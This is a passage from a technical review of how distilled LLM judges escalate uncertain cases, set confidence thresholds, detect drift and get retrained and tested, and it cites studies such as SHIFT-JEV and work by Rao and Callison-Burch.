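| RewardBench | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o's answers | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |
| PPE | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |

The threshold was 0.9 on the first two sets, 0.99 on the third and 0.95 on the last. On the first two sets combined, the system escalated 31.5% of pairs and cost 41% as much as GPT-6. It judged 93.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6. It could beat GPT-6 because JEV and GPT-6 made different mistakes on RewardBench, and JEV tended to be confident on pairs that it got right and GPT-6 got wrong. On the harder sets, JEV was seldom confident enough to avoid escalation, so the system saved little money.

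Even a small share of escalated cases can account for most of the cost. *SAGE*'s teacher costs 92 times as much as its student, so escalating 10% of cases would make the system about 10 times as expensive as the student alone (1 + 0.1 × 92 = 10.2). That is still 11% of the cost of using the teacher for every case.

### Errors that escalation misses

Confident mistakes never reach the stronger judge. When JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.8% of RewardBench pairs and 5.7% of JudgeBench pairs. Two kinds of input made its confidence much less useful:

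- **Misleading style.** On RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, 7.9% of JEV's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% where the right answer was more elaborate. With a threshold of 0.9, the system was right on 89.1% of the misleading pairs and GPT-6 on 90.1%.
- **Long answers with no reference text.** When JEV had to spot false claims in general responses without any source to check them against, it was right only 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence was no higher on its correct verdicts than on its mistakes, so no threshold would help. GPT-5.4 did little better, at 56.0%.

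The problem with style should concern anyone distilling a judge, since *RM-Distiller*'s preference-only student had the same weakness in a more severe form.

Escalation also fails when the stronger judge makes the same mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two decision models, JEV and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM judges that cost 16 to 357 times as much. The judges marked essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. When JEV was confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

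As a result, escalation gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose the thresholds using the test labels. More expensive models from the same companies did not help more. Some of the shared errors may occur because the judges read the scale differently from people, since most of them gave lower marks than people did. The overlap also depends on the task. On JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors.

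The obvious model for a distilled student to escalate to is its teacher, but catching mistakes that the student learned from the teacher's labels requires a person, an exact check or a model that makes different mistakes. The developer should also keep auditing the student's confident verdicts, since otherwise nobody will look at them again.

### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on the data. Li and colleagues choose it with about 100 labelled cases from the intended use. For each case, $d$ is 1 if the system with escalation is right and the stronger judge alone is wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. They pick the lowest threshold that satisfies

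$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02$$

where $\bar d$ is the average, $s_d$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of cases. This allows a loss of two percentage points and leaves a margin for chance. In simulations with about 100 labels, the thresholds it chose lost more than two points about 5% of the time. Requiring only that the measured average be above −0.02 did so 40–50% of the time. Choosing a separate threshold for each kind of data reduced the risk to under 1%.

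The difference between a reward model's scores for two answers can serve as a measure of its confidence. Li and colleagues tried this with Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, using a single threshold and GPT-6 as the stronger judge. The combination scored 2.8 points higher than GPT-6 alone on RewardBench but 6.7 points lower on JudgeBench.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee on the error rate among the cases a model answers. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to choose among fixed options on tasks such as sorting news by topic. Neither they nor Li and colleagues tested a student known to be distilled from a judge, because the Qwen3 models learned from labelled data and TypeSafe has not published JEV's size or training method. But both groups' methods need only a probability for each verdict, which many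 distilled students also provide.

*SHIFT-JEV* gives each case a risk score that combines several signs of uncertainty, and answers only if the risk is below a threshold. To certify a threshold, Saeed and colleagues do the following:

1. Split the labelled data in half, and use one half to fit the risk score and propose thresholds.
2. Test the thresholds on the other half, starting with the strictest.
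3. Pass a threshold if, with 90% confidence, the error rate among the answered cases is below the target.
4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

With a target of 10%, a threshold that answers 100 cases passes with 5 errors and fails with 6. With a target of 5%, it can make only one error. The guarantee applies to new data that resembles the labelled data, so the team also tested the thresholds on nine kinds of changed data, with three training runs for each. These are the results for a target of 10%:

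| Rule | Model | Cases answered | Average error rate | Tests over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SHIFT-JEV* | 0.6B | 33% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 |
| | 4B | 60% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |
| Simpler risk score | 0.6B | 38% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| | 4B | 56% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| Highest probability only | 0.6B | 43% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| | 4B | 56% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |

The full method did no better overall than a simpler risk score, but both were much safer than relying on the small model's highest probability. This may be partly because the tasks had from 2 to 77 options, and a probability of 0.6 means something different with 77 options than with 2. A yes-or-no verifier always has two options, so it might lose less by using its probability alone.

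With a target error rate of 5%, *SHIFT-JEV* answered none of the changed cases with the small model and 1.4% of them with the larger one. The labelled sets were too small to certify an error rate that low unless the model made almost no mistakes.

### Noticing a change without labels

A developer can also watch how often the student gives each verdict. Suppose it normally accepts 60% of answers, but accepts only 20 of the latest 50. The expected counts are 30 accepted and 20 rejected, and a chi-squared test measures how far the actual counts are from them:

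$$\chi^2 = \frac{(20-30)^2}{30} + \frac{(30-20)^2}{20} = 8.3$$

A value above 3.8 would happen by chance about 5% of the time in a single test. A developer who tests continuously needs a higher limit, because each additional test could produce a false alarm.

Saeed and colleagues used a test like this to detect changes in how often each label was the correct one. It caught 95% of them with the small model and 99% with the larger one, typically after about 36 cases. Methods that monitored the model's confidence or the content of the inputs caught at most 1%, because each case still looked normal by itself. The test's false alarm rates were 6% and 10%, above the target of 5%.

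The test shows that something has changed, but only gold labels can show whether it is a problem.

### Which cases to label again

When an audit shows that the student has become less accurate, the teacher can label many recent answers for retraining. If the teacher is an ensemble, the developer should first re-estimate its weights on those answers. Gold labels are much scarcer, so the developer should choose carefully which cases get them.

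Another human label on an uncertain case adds little if the uncertainty comes from disagreement among people. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) therefore separately estimates the uncertainty due to the judge's lack of knowledge. The method treats the judge's prediction as equivalent to a certain number of human labels and adds the real labels to it. Another label can therefore add less information to a case that already has many.

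Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences with 100 human labels each, where the judge predicted how people's labels would be divided. Each rule chose a tenth of the cases for more labels. Choosing by lack of knowledge removed 15.0 units of prediction error, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the cases with the fewest labels removed 14.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best result. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the cases, so the test couldn't show whether the more complex method helps when familiarity varies. The test also measured the improvement in predictions for the chosen cases, without retraining the judge.

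A judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. In another of Lail's experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how a die would roll from a description. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no useful information and 0.4 when it was told only that the die was weighted, although its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases.

Choosing carefully which examples people check can save a lot of labelling. *AURA* (2026), a method for auditing judges with few human checks, corrected verdicts on coding questions using about 101 checked examples for GPT-5.4 and about 279 for a small Qwen judge. The methods it outperformed used 590 and 1,777, respectively.

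The developer must keep the chosen cases separate from the random audit. Suppose a student is right on 60% of the tenth of cases where it is least certain and on 97% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 93%, but an audit of only the uncertain cases would put it at 60%.

### Mixing old and new data

Training only on new cases can make a student forget the old ones. *SHIFT-JEV* trains on both new cases and stored old ones, about half of which are cases the model only narrowly got right. It also penalises the model for changing its outputs on the old cases.

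Saeed and colleagues tested this over four stages with 300 labelled cases each. Three stages added new tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, and one added only more of the original data. At the end, the 0.6B model was right on 70.5% of cases across all the tasks, compared with 66.3–68.1% for five other training methods. Leaving out the old cases lowered its accuracy by 4.8 points. But adding old cases to ordinary fine-tuning made no difference to average accuracy, so they seem to help only with the rest of the method.

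The amount of new data also matters. With 75 labelled bank questions, *SHIFT-JEV* rejected the update because it brought too little benefit. With 150, accuracy on those questions rose from 18% to 40%, and with 300 it rose to 47%, while accuracy on the original tasks barely changed. In the shelf-life study described earlier, judges retrained on newer models' answers gained an average of 4 points, so a developer should expect smaller gains than those on the bank questions.

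### Testing the new student before using it

*SHIFT-JEV* accepts an update only if accuracy on old cases drops by no more than 5 points and the new model does significantly better than the old one on 80 new cases that neither has trained on. The comparison on new cases counts only those where exactly one model is right. If the new model is right on 12 of these and the old model on 5, a split at least that favourable would happen by chance 7% of the time, and the update passes because the limit is 10%. If the split is 11 to 6, the probability is 17% and the update fails, even though accuracy on the new cases rose by 6 points.

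With the 0.6B model, the tests correctly accepted every update for a new task and rejected the one where there was nothing new to learn. An earlier version updated the model only if it was doing worse on the new data than before. In every run, it skipped one of the new tasks because the model was doing no worse there, even though training could have made it much better.

With the 4B model, the tests were too strict. In all three runs, they rejected an update on financial tweets that gained 2.5 to 7.5 points, because 80 cases were too few to confirm gains of that size. The model finished 0.4 to 1.4 points behind the methods that always update, although those differences were not statistically significant.

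A developer can test on many more answers with the same number of gold labels by running the old and new students on the same live answers and labeling only those where their verdicts differ. When two yes-or-no verdicts match, both are right or both are wrong, so the case doesn't affect the difference in accuracy. If the students disagree on 10% of answers and the new one is 3 points more accurate, detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 690 answers, but only about 69 of them need gold labels.

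An overall gain can hide a loss on rare or important cases, so these need their own test. Retraining also changes the student's error rates and confidence, so the developer has to measure its sensitivity and specificity again and choose new thresholds. When Saeed and colleagues did this after the last update, with 160 labelled cases for each task, the 0.6B model's error rate on its original tasks was 11.6%, above the 10% limit. A few hundred more labels would make the new thresholds more reliable.
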